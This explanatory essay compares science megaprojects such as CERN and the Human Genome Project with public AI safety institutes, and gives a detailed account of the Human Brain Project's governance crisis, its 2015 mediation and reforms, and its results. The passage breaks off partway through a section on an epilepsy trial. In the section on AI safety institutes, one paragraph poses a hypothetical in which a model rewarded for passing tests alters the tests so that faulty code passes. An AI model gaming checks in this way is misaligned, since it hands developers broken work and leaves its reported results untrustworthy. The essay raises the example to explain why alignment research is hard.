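# What science megaprojects teach about public AI safety institutes

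## What are science megaprojects and public AI safety institutes?

A science megaproject is a research programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, in which many institutions work for years towards a shared goal or around a shared instrument. Examples include particle accelerators, space telescopes and the sequencing of human DNA. Public artificial intelligence (AI) safety institutes are newer and smaller. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and do or fund research on the models' risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023.

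Some people want governments to fund AI research, including work on safety, on the scale of the largest physics laboratories. These proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments have run large science projects since the Second World War. Some succeeded, some collapsed, and scientists still argue about others. That record is the best available evidence on how a much larger public programme of AI safety research might work, though it comes from fields that differ from AI in important ways.

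### Science megaprojects

Large science projects were first called "big science", then "megascience". Europhysics News (1993) recorded "megaprojects" as a common label at a time when governments had begun to worry together about rising costs. None of these terms has a sharp definition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995), a study for the US Congress, starts with the old formula "big money plus big machines" and adds large teams of scientists and engineers, more layers of management than ordinary research needs, and funding that almost always comes from governments.

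Cost is probably the most important mark of a megaproject, according to the study. In its table of projects, construction costs, many of them still estimates at the time, ranged from $115 million for the Stanford Linear Collider, an American particle accelerator, to $38 billion for the space station. LIGO, an American observatory for gravitational waves, was listed at $231 million and CERN's Large Hadron Collider at $2.3 billion. These figures are hard to compare. The Large Hadron Collider would have cost roughly twice as much under American accounting rules, and the estimate left out its detectors.

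Big biology looks a little different. *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges “on the way to integrative human neuroscience”* (Tretter, Löffler-Stastka and colleagues, 2026) lists broadly accepted aims, promises of applications, strict data standards and an industrial style of work among the field's typical features, but not expensive machines.

Two projects of the same size can need very different management. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Structures of International Large-Scale Science Partnerships* sorts large partnerships by organisation into facilities that serve many users, projects with a set list of questions, and networks that pool data. For deciding who should direct the research, it is more useful to sort them by what the participants agree on at the start, which may be an instrument, a task, or little more than a question.

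CERN is the standard example of a shared instrument. Particle physicists need accelerators that no single laboratory, university or country can build and maintain. *Big Biology* (Vermeulen, 2016), which compares large projects in physics and the life sciences, describes this as the main reason for research to gather in one place. Once the machine runs, scientists in many countries can analyse its data. They can agree on what to build even if they expect different results.

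The Human Genome Project set out to read the sequence of chemical letters in human DNA, a task that laboratories could divide. One laboratory could take one stretch of a chromosome while another took the next, and everyone could see how much remained. Much of the work was dull, and the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner joked that prisoners should do it. The public consortium consisted of 16 research groups in 48 laboratories, by Vermeulen's count. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (October 2015) puts the genome project's cost at roughly $3 billion over 13 years.

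The Human Brain Project, which the European Commission selected in 2013 for funding of up to €1 billion, set out to answer the open question of how the brain works. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, proposed to do this by simulating a whole human brain on a supercomputer. Many neuroscientists doubted that even a successful simulation would explain memory or emotion, so the field had no shared way to tell whether the project was getting closer to an answer. Tretter and colleagues think the dominance of large projects is especially troublesome in a field that, like this one, lacks a clear conceptual framework. Within two years the project was in a public dispute over its science and management.

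A project can fit more than one type. The Human Brain Project also set out to build software and data tools for other researchers, which is closer to building a shared instrument. Some of its sharpest critics supported that part of the plan.

### Weinberg's worries about big science

Doubts about research on this scale are as old as the phrase "big science", which the physicist Alvin Weinberg popularised in a 1961 article for the journal *Science*. Weinberg had worked on the wartime atomic bomb programme and was running Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the large American research centres that grew out of it. Scientific American quotes him asking whether projects such as particle colliders and crewed spaceflight were "ruining science" or "ruining us financially".

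Weinberg worried about the effect of politics on science. Very expensive projects need approval from legislators, who have to justify the spending to the public and can defend a dramatic project more easily than a subtle one. As the historian Joseph D. Martin explains in *On Monuments and Scientific Revolutions*, Weinberg feared that if congressional committees rather than scientific meetings settled questions of merit, "the spectacular rather than the perceptive becomes the scientific standard". Weinberg also complained that a "journalistic flavor" was entering research, and that easy access to large sums left scientists "spending money instead of thought".

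Weinberg's critique was also about what a society gives up. He compared accelerators and rockets with the pyramids and medieval cathedrals, and warned that cultures which put too much of their talent into monuments, at the expense of human well-being, had usually fared badly.

That last claim is a very broad reading of history, and it is hard to know what evidence would count against it. The claim about politics is easier to check. In 1969 Senator Pastore of Rhode Island was trying to win $250 million for the accelerator laboratory now called Fermilab. He had to sell the project to colleagues who were asking about hunger and bad housing, and he complained that nobody could tell him exactly what the machine was meant to find. The physicists did not know. Nearly half a century later Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Scientific American that members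 of Congress always wanted to hear about the new idea and did not want to pay for more of the same.

Both stories fit Weinberg's account of the pressure on scientists to promise something striking, but neither shows that the research got worse. Fermilab received its money without making such a promise.

In his 1967 book on big science, Weinberg argued that society could not do without large laboratories with a mission, and Martin notes that he held back from opposing any particular project. He wanted to keep big science inside the national laboratories and out of the universities, where he thought it would do more damage.

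### Public AI safety institutes

The institutes grew out of a different worry, that governments understood too little about a technology that private companies were developing very quickly. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes in their first year as technical bodies inside government, with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such a body can report that a model is dangerous but cannot itself block its release. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing but also has regulatory powers, so it only partly fits this description.

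A public AI safety institute mainly tests models, the trained systems behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Staff give the model a range of tasks and study what it does. They might check whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon. The results can go to the company that built the model, and they also give ministers and officials an independent view of what the technology can do.

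Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. It has more than 100 technical staff. It tests models, briefs policymakers, does its own research and gives grants to researchers elsewhere. An institute's managers can reassign their own staff within days, but with outside researchers they mostly have to choose well whom to fund at the start.

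Private companies own nearly all frontier models, so an institute depends on those companies for access. The British institute advertises its priority access to leading models to attract recruits. Araujo and colleagues report the objection that a close relationship with industry, though productive, may compromise an institute's impartiality.

AI safety research covers two broad kinds of danger. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a paper on possible global bodies for AI, distinguishes misuse by people from accidents caused by the system itself, for instance because it is unreliable or misaligned. Alignment research addresses misalignment by looking for ways to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

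Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by fixing the fault or by altering the tests so that the faulty program passes. Both strategies produce the same score, and the developers may not have time to read every line the model writes. This makes it hard to find out which strategy the model has learned and how to change the training so that it learns to fix the fault. Researchers might look for an answer in the training method, the model's internal workings, or better ways for people to check its work. Nobody yet has an agreed test that would show the general problem is solved, which makes alignment research more like brain science than genome sequencing.

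The institutes were not megaprojects when they began. Araujo and colleagues list about £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for the American one for 2024/2025. Without adjusting for inflation, the British sum is a little more than half of the 1995 estimate for building LIGO. The comparison with megaprojects is therefore most relevant to what the institutes might become, and to the much bigger programmes that some people want alongside them or in their place.

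### Centralization of money, decisions and facilities

Arguments about large research programmes are often about whether they should be "centralized", which can mean at least three things. Funding is centralized when most of the money comes through one funder or budget. Decisions are centralized when a few people choose the research questions and teams. Facilities are centralized when the work depends on one site or machine. A programme can centralize any one of these without the others.

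The Human Brain Project spread its work and facilities across 112 institutions, but its decisions were centralised. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and through it the distribution of funds, according to the mediation report that Scientific American summarises. The American BRAIN Initiative, which the Obama administration announced in the same year, also raised its money as a single national project, but many teams competed for its grants under ordinary peer review, in which other scientists judge each proposal.

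Astronomy has the reverse arrangement. The ALMA radio telescope's dishes all stand on one high plateau in northern Chile. It cost $1.4 billion to build, with money from North America, Europe and East Asia. Astronomers around the world send in about 1,800 proposals a year for using it, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Much smaller facilities can work the same way. Vermeulen describes a biology department at the University of York that put its costly equipment and the specialists who run it in one place. Researchers there could choose their own subjects, such as spiders or plants, and come in when they needed a machine.

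These distinctions matter because a good argument for one kind of centralization is easily mistaken for an argument for another. If alignment researchers need more computing power than any university can afford, that is a reason to pool money and perhaps build a shared computing centre, but not yet a reason to let the centre's director decide which ideas about alignment deserve a trial. Having a single director requires a separate argument, for example that the problem is urgent and that scattered teams would duplicate work or leave important gaps.

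### Who steers, how much is concentrated, and who can stop the money

Any programme of this sort has to settle who steers its science, meaning who decides which questions to pursue, who should pursue them, and when to give up on an approach. Some of these decisions come before a project exists. Weinberg's 1964 article *Criteria for Scientific Choice* separated the choice among fields, such as particle physics or oceanography, from the choice among institutions, such as universities, government laboratories or companies. A government could be right that alignment deserves public money and still give that money to the wrong sort of institution. *Findings and Recommendations*, part of a 2003 National Academies study of large biomedical projects in the United States, called for broad consultation with the relevant scientists before any funding began, followed by peer review of specific proposals.

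How much a project should concentrate can differ for its money, decisions and facilities, and it also depends on the type of project. A shared particle accelerator has to be built at a particular site, so some concentration is unavoidable. The case for choosing a single approach early is much weaker when a project is investigating an open question, because nobody knows which approach will work.

Governments can also stop funding a project. A programme that runs for ten years will outlast many of the ministers and legislators who approved it, and their successors may have other priorities. Rising cost is a common source of trouble. The American Institute of Physics' *CRS Analyzes Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) reports on a congressional review of 30 large American projects, in which every terminated project had seen its estimated cost rise significantly. Congress cancelled the Superconducting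 Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, during construction in 1993, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered the failure to attract foreign partners a principal factor.

Some projects have the opposite problem and are very hard to end. Vermeulen argues that older big science keeps getting funded mainly because it already exists, with an organisation and long experience of lobbying behind it. The National Academies found that the US National Institutes of Health had never had a good way of closing established programmes, and warned against letting large projects become permanent merely because of their size. They wanted each project to have clear goals, regular checks against milestones and a plan for ending. Their suggestions included providing two or three years of funding for winding down, and renting buildings instead of owning them.

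## What went wrong in the governance of the Human Brain Project?

Nine months after the Human Brain Project began, more than 150 neuroscientists threatened to boycott it. They objected to its science and to the way a few people ran it. These complaints are hard to separate because those few people had just used their authority to change the science. By the autumn of 2015, the project had gone through mediation and was setting up new management, and its founder had lost his place in the executive leadership.

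### A ten-year promise and a closed jury

Henry Markram began working on simulated brains in 2005, when he founded the Blue Brain Project at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. His team set out to model a cortical column, a group of about 100,000 neurons in a rat's brain that many researchers regard as a working unit, using an IBM supercomputer. In a public talk in 2009, Markram proposed modeling all 86 billion neurons of the human brain. Scientific American quotes him as telling the audience, "We can do it within 10 years", and reports that he suggested the model might even be conscious. Elsewhere he raised the possibility of drug discovery by simulation, fewer animal experiments and robots with cognitive skills.

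The European Commission was then designing a scheme that suited him. Its officials feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in digital technology, and in 2009 they proposed the Future and Emerging Technologies (FET) Flagships, research programmes that would each last ten years and cost about €1 billion. The Commission's department for computing and communications was in charge.

The competition began openly. *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017), the official review of the scheme, reports that the Commission consulted scientists in early 2010, published a call that July and received 21 eligible proposals. In January 2011 it picked six and gave each team about €1.5 million to spend a year refining its plans and finding supporters. The teams submitted full proposals at the end of October 2012. A panel of 25 experts compared them, and on 28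 January 2013 the Commission announced that the brain project and a project on the material graphene had won.

That last step was much less open. The Commission did not name the 25 experts, even after the decision. According to Scientific American, they included at least one neuroscientist, with the rest from other fields. Because the proposals were so different, including one about companion robots, the jury could hardly have been made up entirely of neuroscientists. But it needed good advice on whether simulating a brain was feasible, and outsiders could not tell whether it got any.

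The Commission told the magazine that secrecy protected the experts from "repercussions" in their personal and professional lives. This is a reasonable worry, and reviewers of ordinary grants are often anonymous. But a bad decision on an ordinary grant wastes little money, and a rejected applicant can try another funder. In this case, one panel helped decide how to spend up to a billion euros over ten years, in a field where many specialists already thought the winning idea was wrong. When the Commission chose the project, Markram had not yet published a comprehensive peer-reviewed paper on Blue Brain's findings.

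The jury's judgement may also have mattered less than it seems, because the plan changed afterwards. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the project's first phase, writes in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that the document Markram and EPFL finally agreed with the Commission was "quite different" from the one they had entered in the contest. It gave more weight to databases and supercomputing and less to basic brain science. Limits on experiments with monkeys and other primates soon followed, without the unanimous consent of the scientific directors. Frégnac thinks these changes were meant to please the Commission's information technology directorate and to reduce pressure from campaigners against animal experiments, though this is his interpretation of other people's motives. If his account of the documents is right, the Commission funded a different project from the one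 the jury had approved.

The scientists who joined also bear some responsibility. Frégnac says most participants were convinced from the start that nobody would simulate a complete human brain in ten years. During the crisis, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) wrote in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that people like them had signed up anyway because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again and they trusted that the details would be worked out collectively. The early plans listed more than 240 laboratories.

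In 2011 Markram fell out with theoretical neuroscientists over the project's research plan. The Bernstein centres in Germany and the Gatsby unit in London, among Europe's major institutes in the field, withdrew before the grant began. So the Commission had some warning that the field was divided, at least if its officials asked who had dropped out.

### Three directors and a narrower plan

The project started in October 2013 with 80 organisations, and a competitive call brought in 32 more the following March, according to EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*. EPFL coordinated the project, and a three-person executive committee was in charge. According to Haueis and Slaby's study of the controversy, its members were Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier. Markram and Frackowiak were professors at EPFL.

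Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given nearly all the power over design, management and decisions to one university and three scientists. They pointed out that even a public grant of a few tens of thousands of euros usually comes with rigid oversight, and that projects of this size normally go to bodies with experienced managers, such as CERN or the European Space Agency. Frégnac later explained that this was partly because no other European institution with similar experience had volunteered. He also saw a possible conflict of interest, since EPFL was already running Blue Brain with IBM.

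The Commission was supposed to pay for about half of the programme, called the core project. The rest would come from partnering projects, whose scientists had to raise their own money from national agencies or other funders and then ask the Human Brain Project's management to accept them.

In the spring of 2014 the executives announced their plans for the second and much larger phase. They dropped research on non-human primates and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases, which map the brain's cells and connections but do not test what they do. They also removed the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces memory, attention, decisions and the like. Its 18 principal investigators left, including the director, Stanislas Dehaene. In 2014 Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the 18 had resigned over the plan. In 2023 Frégnac wrote that the "triumvirate"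 had expelled the whole group. The two accounts may differ only in emphasis, since the plan removed the subproject whether or not they resigned.

The cut bore directly on the central scientific dispute. A detailed model of a million neurons, run on a supercomputer, will produce patterns of electrical activity. To find out whether these patterns are right, researchers have to compare them with a living brain that is doing something, and say beforehand what result would count against the model. Frégnac and Laurent thought the project had no hypotheses to test in this way, and nobody had a detailed map of the brain's connections to guide the model. They wrote that without a loop between hypotheses and experiments, building a huge database to feed simulations was at best a waste of time and money.

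The project's leaders said the critics had misunderstood the order of work. Neuroscientists were producing vast amounts of data, but apart from papers and databases they had no technology for sharing, organising and combining it. The core project would therefore build six computing platforms first. Once these were in place, cognitive and behavioural research would become the most important part of the project's neuroscience. On this view, the executives had only moved cognitive neuroscience to the partnering projects. Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014) explained that the move meant the researchers could no longer claim the same financial support.

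The leaders' position had some merit. Frégnac and Laurent themselves complained that the field had no common format for its databases, and somebody has to do that work. The leaders' supporters also argued that biologists had attacked the Human Genome Project in its early days and had turned out to be wrong. But the genome project had a well-defined task. Frackowiak's comparison, "a CERN for the brain", had a similar problem, because physicists at CERN share an instrument that collects data for testing hypotheses.

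The weakest part of the defence was the idea that engineers could finish the tools before properly involving the researchers who would use them. A year later the project's managers had largely abandoned this idea. In slides for the project's public funders, Human Brain Project (2015), they wrote that research needs must drive infrastructure, "or else there will be no users".

### The open letter

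On 7 July 2014 the critics published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), coordinated by Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva. It had 154 signatures that day, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later, and Haim Sompolinsky, who co-authored the 2011 paper introducing the Human Brain Project with Markram.

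The signatories said the project had kept getting narrower. Many laboratories had refused to join at the start because they thought its approach was too narrow, more had left during the first phase, and now an entire subproject was being dropped. One member of the project's internal scientific advisory board had resigned. The Commission was about to review the first phase and the plan for the next one, and the signatories wanted that review to be transparent. They predicted that it would find "substantial failures", especially in the quality of governance and the consortium's flexibility and openness.

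If the review could not fix the problems, they wanted the money moved to neuroscience in general, and suggested the European Research Council, which gives grants to individual scientists. If the Commission would not do that, they pledged not to apply for partnering projects and to urge their colleagues not to apply either.

The threat of a boycott was serious because about half of the programme depended on outside scientists who would bring their own money and data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty.

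Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) counted over 500 signatures three days later, and the total eventually passed 800. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, Mainen said that the project, "contrary to how it was sold", had no realistic plan for understanding brain function.

The eight hundred signatories were not necessarily right about the science, and they had interests of their own. Many ran laboratories that might win the individual grants they were recommending, and some had feared from the beginning that one giant project would draw money away from everyone else. But the project needed them as users and partners. Even if it could perhaps have carried on without their approval, it is hard to see how it could have done so without their data.

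The project's leaders said the letter had "saddened" them because it divided the effort to understand the brain, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. They acknowledged that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to a scientific discussion. On 18 July, the Commission said it was confident that the coming evaluation would deal with the criticism, according to Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). It defended the project's freedom to set its own research scope but agreed to examine the management.

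That distinction did not help much here, because the critics complained that three people inside the project were setting the scope and that nobody else could overrule them. The distinction still sounds sensible, since few people want civil servants to choose experiments.

By September, Frégnac and Laurent saw three options. The Commission could remove neuroscience from the project and turn it into a technology programme under a new name. It could split the project in two, with a separate body funding brain research. Or it could restore experimental neuroscience within the project, with funding and review on terms that scientists would accept. They considered the third option the most challenging, and the project roughly followed it.

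### The mediation report

Accounts disagree about who started the mediation, but the formal decision seems to have been made by the project's board of directors. The project's own slides record that the board decided on a mediation in October 2014, a month after Philippe Gillet became its president. The slides do contain one obvious error, since they date the mediators' report to March 2014, four months before the letter that led to it, instead of March 2015. But Mainen, who had no reason to flatter the project, also described the process as "organised by the project". The Commission may well have encouraged the idea. Research Professional News reported that the Commission had requested the mediation, and Gènéthique reported in mid-September 2014 that the Commission had appointed a mediator. Scientific American wrote that Markram started the mediation in March 2015, which cannot be right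 because the mediators had finished by then.

The board put Wolfgang Marquardt in charge. He chaired Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large German research centre that housed one of the project's supercomputers. A committee of 27 scientists heard both sides and wrote a 53-page report. All but two members agreed with the report, which supported the critics on almost every point.

Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) called the committee independent, which is only partly true. Its members included Peter Dayan, who had signed the open letter, and Andreas Herz, who had helped build up the Bernstein centres, which had left the project in 2011. Mediations normally include people involved in the dispute, but their presence makes the committee's agreement with the critics a little less striking, particularly on scientific questions where experts could reasonably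 differ.

The findings on governance depend less on scientific taste. Scientific American reports that the mediators found other conflicts of interest besides the three directors' control of the board and its money. Markram and several other board members had projects that benefited from the board's funding decisions, and Markram belonged to every advisory board while also reporting to them. An adviser who thought the simulation was going badly would have had to say so to a board that included its chief advocate.

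The mediators were describing research money for laboratories, not personal gain. Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid, because the people who know enough to direct a brain project usually have brain research of their own to pay for. Funders therefore normally ask outsiders to review proposals and make interested members leave the room. Dayan told Scientific American that "governance of large science projects is not rocket science" and that he could not remember a project of this size that was so badly run.

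The mediators' main scientific request was to return cognitive and systems neuroscience to the core project. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, they reasoned that its absence undercut the project's ambition to combine and validate different approaches to simulating the brain. They also asked for experiments with primates.

The mediators also thought the project was trying to do too much. They told its directors to set clearer scientific priorities and to break the simulation into smaller, well-defined computing problems that could model particular parts of the brain. The platforms needed more testing by people from several disciplines, including clinical neurology and psychiatry. In a passage quoted by GPS Daily, the mediators asked for a "demonstration of the value added", above all for neuroscience research. They blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the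 brain and curing its diseases, which had damaged its scientific credibility.

Most of this advice would have helped the project discover that something was not working. A smaller model of one brain region can fail within a couple of years, and then the researchers can try something else. Failure is harder to detect early when the promise is to simulate the whole brain by 2023, because until the last year or so the project's defenders can say that the work is unfinished.

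The Commission had also completed its own review, again using reviewers it did not publicly name. Their findings came out a few days before the mediators' and were less explicit about governance. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* summed up their message as reform or die. The project's managers told their funders that the same review was positive and had ranked the project as a good one that had met many of its goals. The reviewers may have said both things, since a project can meet many of its goals while its management is failing.

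### The reforms of 2015

The board of directors acted before either document was public. On 26 February 2015 it voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), and it took over the committee's responsibilities. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* describes a governing board of 22 members. No group of three could outvote the rest of a board that large, but a board of that size is clumsy for day-to-day management, and the project treated it as a stopgap.

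In mid-March the board voted to restore cognitive neuroscience. It also set up a group to design a permanent structure. Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that the group would include current and former managers of international scientific organisations, and the project's slides mention directors from CERN, the European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory, among others. Six months earlier, Frégnac and Laurent had asked why the Commission had not used people with that sort of experience.

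By September 2015 the project had a governance plan to show its funders. A Stakeholder Board was at the top, with a Directorate below it for executive leadership and a separate Science and Infrastructure Board to lead the science. Katrin Amunts, a brain researcher at Jülich, chaired the Science and Infrastructure Board, where the leaders of all the subprojects had seats and discussed the research plan. Giving them seats was probably the most important change for scientific steering, because under the old committee three directors could abolish a subproject whose leader was not among them.

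A board whose members each represent a subproject will be reluctant to close one. The old committee chose badly, but it could make an unpopular choice. Carrozza and colleagues wanted the flagships to have a strategic board more detached from the researchers, with the power to change direction and partners.

The plan also included outside advice from a scientific advisory board, an ethics advisory board, an audit committee and a board for representatives of national infrastructures. The mediators had complained that Markram belonged to all of the project's existing advisory boards. The important question was therefore who would sit on the new boards, which an organisation chart cannot settle.

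To bring cognitive neuroscience back, the managers held an open competition. They published a call on 15 May 2015, gave applicants seven weeks, and chose four projects to share €8 million, about 9 per cent of the €89 million core budget for the next two years. The project had already recruited its 32 extra partners through a call in its first year. The new call was different because it filled a gap in the scientific plan that scientists outside the leadership had identified.

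Christoph Ebell, who became executive director after the crisis, also told Scientific American that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years. This would end the most blatant conflict of interest, provided that the applicants didn't judge the applications themselves. But the Commission funded both flagships through successive two-year grants, so the requirement was less of a special remedy than it sounds. The leaders of the Graphene Flagship, which had no governance crisis, told Carrozza and colleagues that the two-year cycle kept them bidding constantly. The evaluators recommended a longer cycle.

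Markram lost his place in the executive leadership, and his superiors ordered him not to speak to the press. By the autumn of 2015 he had stopped attending the project's internal meetings and was sending a representative.

Opinions differ on how well the reforms worked. Mainen thought the mediation had been done well, but doubted that the new structure would make a practical difference or that anyone would carry out the wider scientific recommendations. Ebell (2016) told the project's funders that it had survived "existential challenges" through an open process and had become a "self-improving system". That description is generous, because the project improved after hundreds of scientists had threatened to boycott it, and until then, in Frégnac and Laurent's view, its directors had deflected criticism instead of addressing it. Amunts, quoted in Helmholtz's *Human Brain Project*, said the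 restructuring had served the project well.

In a more detached assessment in 2017, Carrozza and colleagues judged that the governance of both flagships had become more fit for purpose. They also reported that the early trouble had certainly slowed the brain project and that the quality of its research was still uneven. The project continued until 2023 and received €607 million from the European Union, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024).

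Frégnac remained unconvinced by the reforms. The scientific leadership moved from EPFL to Jülich, and he has the impression that the groups funded from start to finish were those closest to whichever institution was governing at the time. He admits that nobody has done the independent study of the project's networks that could confirm this. He also describes a heavy central administration, with 52 well-paid administrative posts filled at the start, and sees the same pattern in the project's successor organisation. If he is right, the reforms spread influence less widely than formal authority.

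### Markram's management or the Commission's choice

Many people blamed Markram. He had made the promises and dismissed his critics, and he sat on every board that might have restrained him. The decision to drop cognitive neuroscience, which set off the revolt, came from a committee he led. The Commission's rules did not require the three directors to drop it, or to do so in a way that left partners feeling used.

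But this account attributes too much of the project to one man. Destexhe (2021), commenting on a film about Markram in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, points out that the Human Brain Project merged several existing lines of European research. Meier helped lead one of them, which built computer chips based on principles from the brain and entered the project almost intact. A much larger board let the three-member executive committee govern for more than a year, and EPFL also supported the committee.

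Herz, the mediator, told Scientific American that the real problem was how the European Union made decisions, not the project itself. Ebell, the project's new director, said that somebody in a meeting would say the proposal needed to sound more exciting, the applicants would promise more, and soon everyone was repeating it, including the scientists. Politicians liked the idea of Europeans building a brain. Ebell had some reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Brussels, but his account fits Frégnac's recollection that most participants never believed in the ten-year target, and it is close to what Weinberg had feared in the 1960s.

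The Commission's selection procedure did not make a crisis inevitable, since the Graphene Flagship won the same competition, before the same anonymous jury, and caused little controversy. The Commission let each consortium write its own governance rules. The Graphene Flagship's founders put all the leaders of its subprojects on the executive board. The Human Brain Project's rules put the same people in charge of proposing, funding and advising, and nobody at the Commission seems to have objected. Graphene researchers also had a much clearer goal, which may have mattered as much as their board.

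On balance, the Commission's share of the blame looks larger. Ambitious scientists often ask for money and a free hand, and the funder's job is to attach conditions. The Commission could have insisted on independent advisers in 2013 at almost no cost. It could also have asked for a new scientific review when the plan changed after the competition. It began to speak publicly about governance problems only after the open letter. Even then, its oversight had gaps. Frégnac notes that the reviewers often changed between phases, so no group of experts followed the project from beginning to end, even though its objectives kept changing.

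A wider board might have kept cognitive neuroscience in the core project, but the project would still have had a target that most of its own scientists thought out of reach. Carrozza and colleagues concluded that a flagship's objectives should be achievable and have the support of the researchers concerned. They also called for an open and transparent selection process that involved national governments from the start, since those governments were supposed to pay for much of the work. By then the Commission was preparing another flagship, on quantum technologies, and had begun by seeking support from scientists, companies and national authorities.

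## What did the Human Brain Project achieve?

The Human Brain Project never simulated a human brain. By the time it stopped funding research in September 2023, its scientists had produced a detailed brain atlas, two experimental computing systems, more than 3,000 publications and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and tools for brain research. They had also helped develop a computer model, now in a clinical trial, for planning epilepsy surgery.

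The project failed to deliver what Markram promised in 2009. It did much better against the more modest goals it adopted after the 2015 mediation. It is harder to say whether other researchers would have done more with the same money, which is probably what a government considering another megaproject most needs to know.

### The promised simulation

The project produced detailed models of parts of the brain, instead of the whole brain that Markram had promised. Its model of CA1, a region important for memory, has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. That is about one neuron for every 17,000 in a human brain.

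By the end, the project's own scientists had given up the idea of a full replica of the brain. In a 2023 white paper that Frégnac quotes, they wrote that such a replica was "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

The formal documents had always been more careful. Pipa and colleagues quote the original grant proposal, which aimed to build a computing infrastructure for brain researchers around the world and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". It gave no date for the emulation. The project's defenders can say that it delivered roughly what the proposal described. But the neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved in the project, told Scientific American that it might never have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, it is fair to judge the project by that goal.

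Markram kept working on detailed simulation at the Blue Brain Project, which the Swiss government funded separately. The project ran until the end of 2024 and produced around 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 18 million lines of code, according to EPFL's *Blue Brain Project*. Its final target was the mouse brain, which is much smaller than the human brain.

In EPFL's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the team says its software can semi-automatically build models of mouse brains and of parts of rat and human brains. Each model represents an average brain rather than a particular animal's, and simplifies the less familiar regions. A non-profit foundation launched in 2025 now offers the tools to other researchers.

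This is the team's own verdict, and building a model is easier than showing that it behaves like a mouse's brain. Blue Brain is still a useful comparison, because it had almost twenty years, steady public money and the same leader throughout, yet only got as far as a mouse brain. The turmoil at the Human Brain Project therefore cannot be the main reason nobody had simulated a human brain by 2023.

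### The atlas, the chips and EBRAINS

The brain atlas is probably the project's most solid product. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, scanned the slices and reassembled the images in three dimensions. Anatomists draw boundaries between areas where the arrangement of cells changes. Because people's brains differ, the maps combine several brains and give the probability that a point belongs to a given area.

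The atlas has more than 200 of these maps. While making them, researchers identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex that contribute to memory, language, attention and the processing of music. Others combined the maps with an American atlas of gene activity and linked changes in gene activity associated with depression to changes in one region of the frontal lobe. In 2024 about 1,500 people used the atlas each month, which seems respectable for such a specialised reference work.

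The project also developed neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. Engineers hope such machines will learn from experience while using much less energy than ordinary computers. The project turned two of them, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, into services that outside researchers can use, and did preparatory work for a second generation of each.

EBRAINS brings most of this together. Pipa and colleagues count more than 1,000 datasets, 250 models and 160 compatible tools, with access to supercomputers to run them. According to the project's own closing report, EBRAINS had 8,475 returning users at 1,491 institutions when the project ended. These user figures do not show what people did with EBRAINS or whether they could have done it elsewhere.

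Frégnac asks how much of Europe's neuroscience data ever reached the databases. He writes that the project set aside no significant money to convert laboratories' existing records to a common format. Old recordings from animals that few people still study, such as cats and electric fish, may never be added. Yet the project's leaders had justified it by pointing to all the data that nobody was combining.

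The project exceeded nine of the 15 performance targets it set itself. It did especially well on the number of institutions that used EBRAINS or contributed to it. It also led to 12 new companies. The number of patents is less clear, because Pipa and colleagues report 92 filings in one passage but 12 granted patents and 35 pending in another.

### The epilepsy trial

About a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can try to remove the part of the brain where the seizures begin, but only about half of these operations stop the seizures. That rate has barely improved in 50 years, according to the trial registration *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. The difficulty is often finding the right place. Doctors can put electrodes deep into the brain, but a seizure may spread through several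 regions almost at once, and the electrodes cover only some of them.

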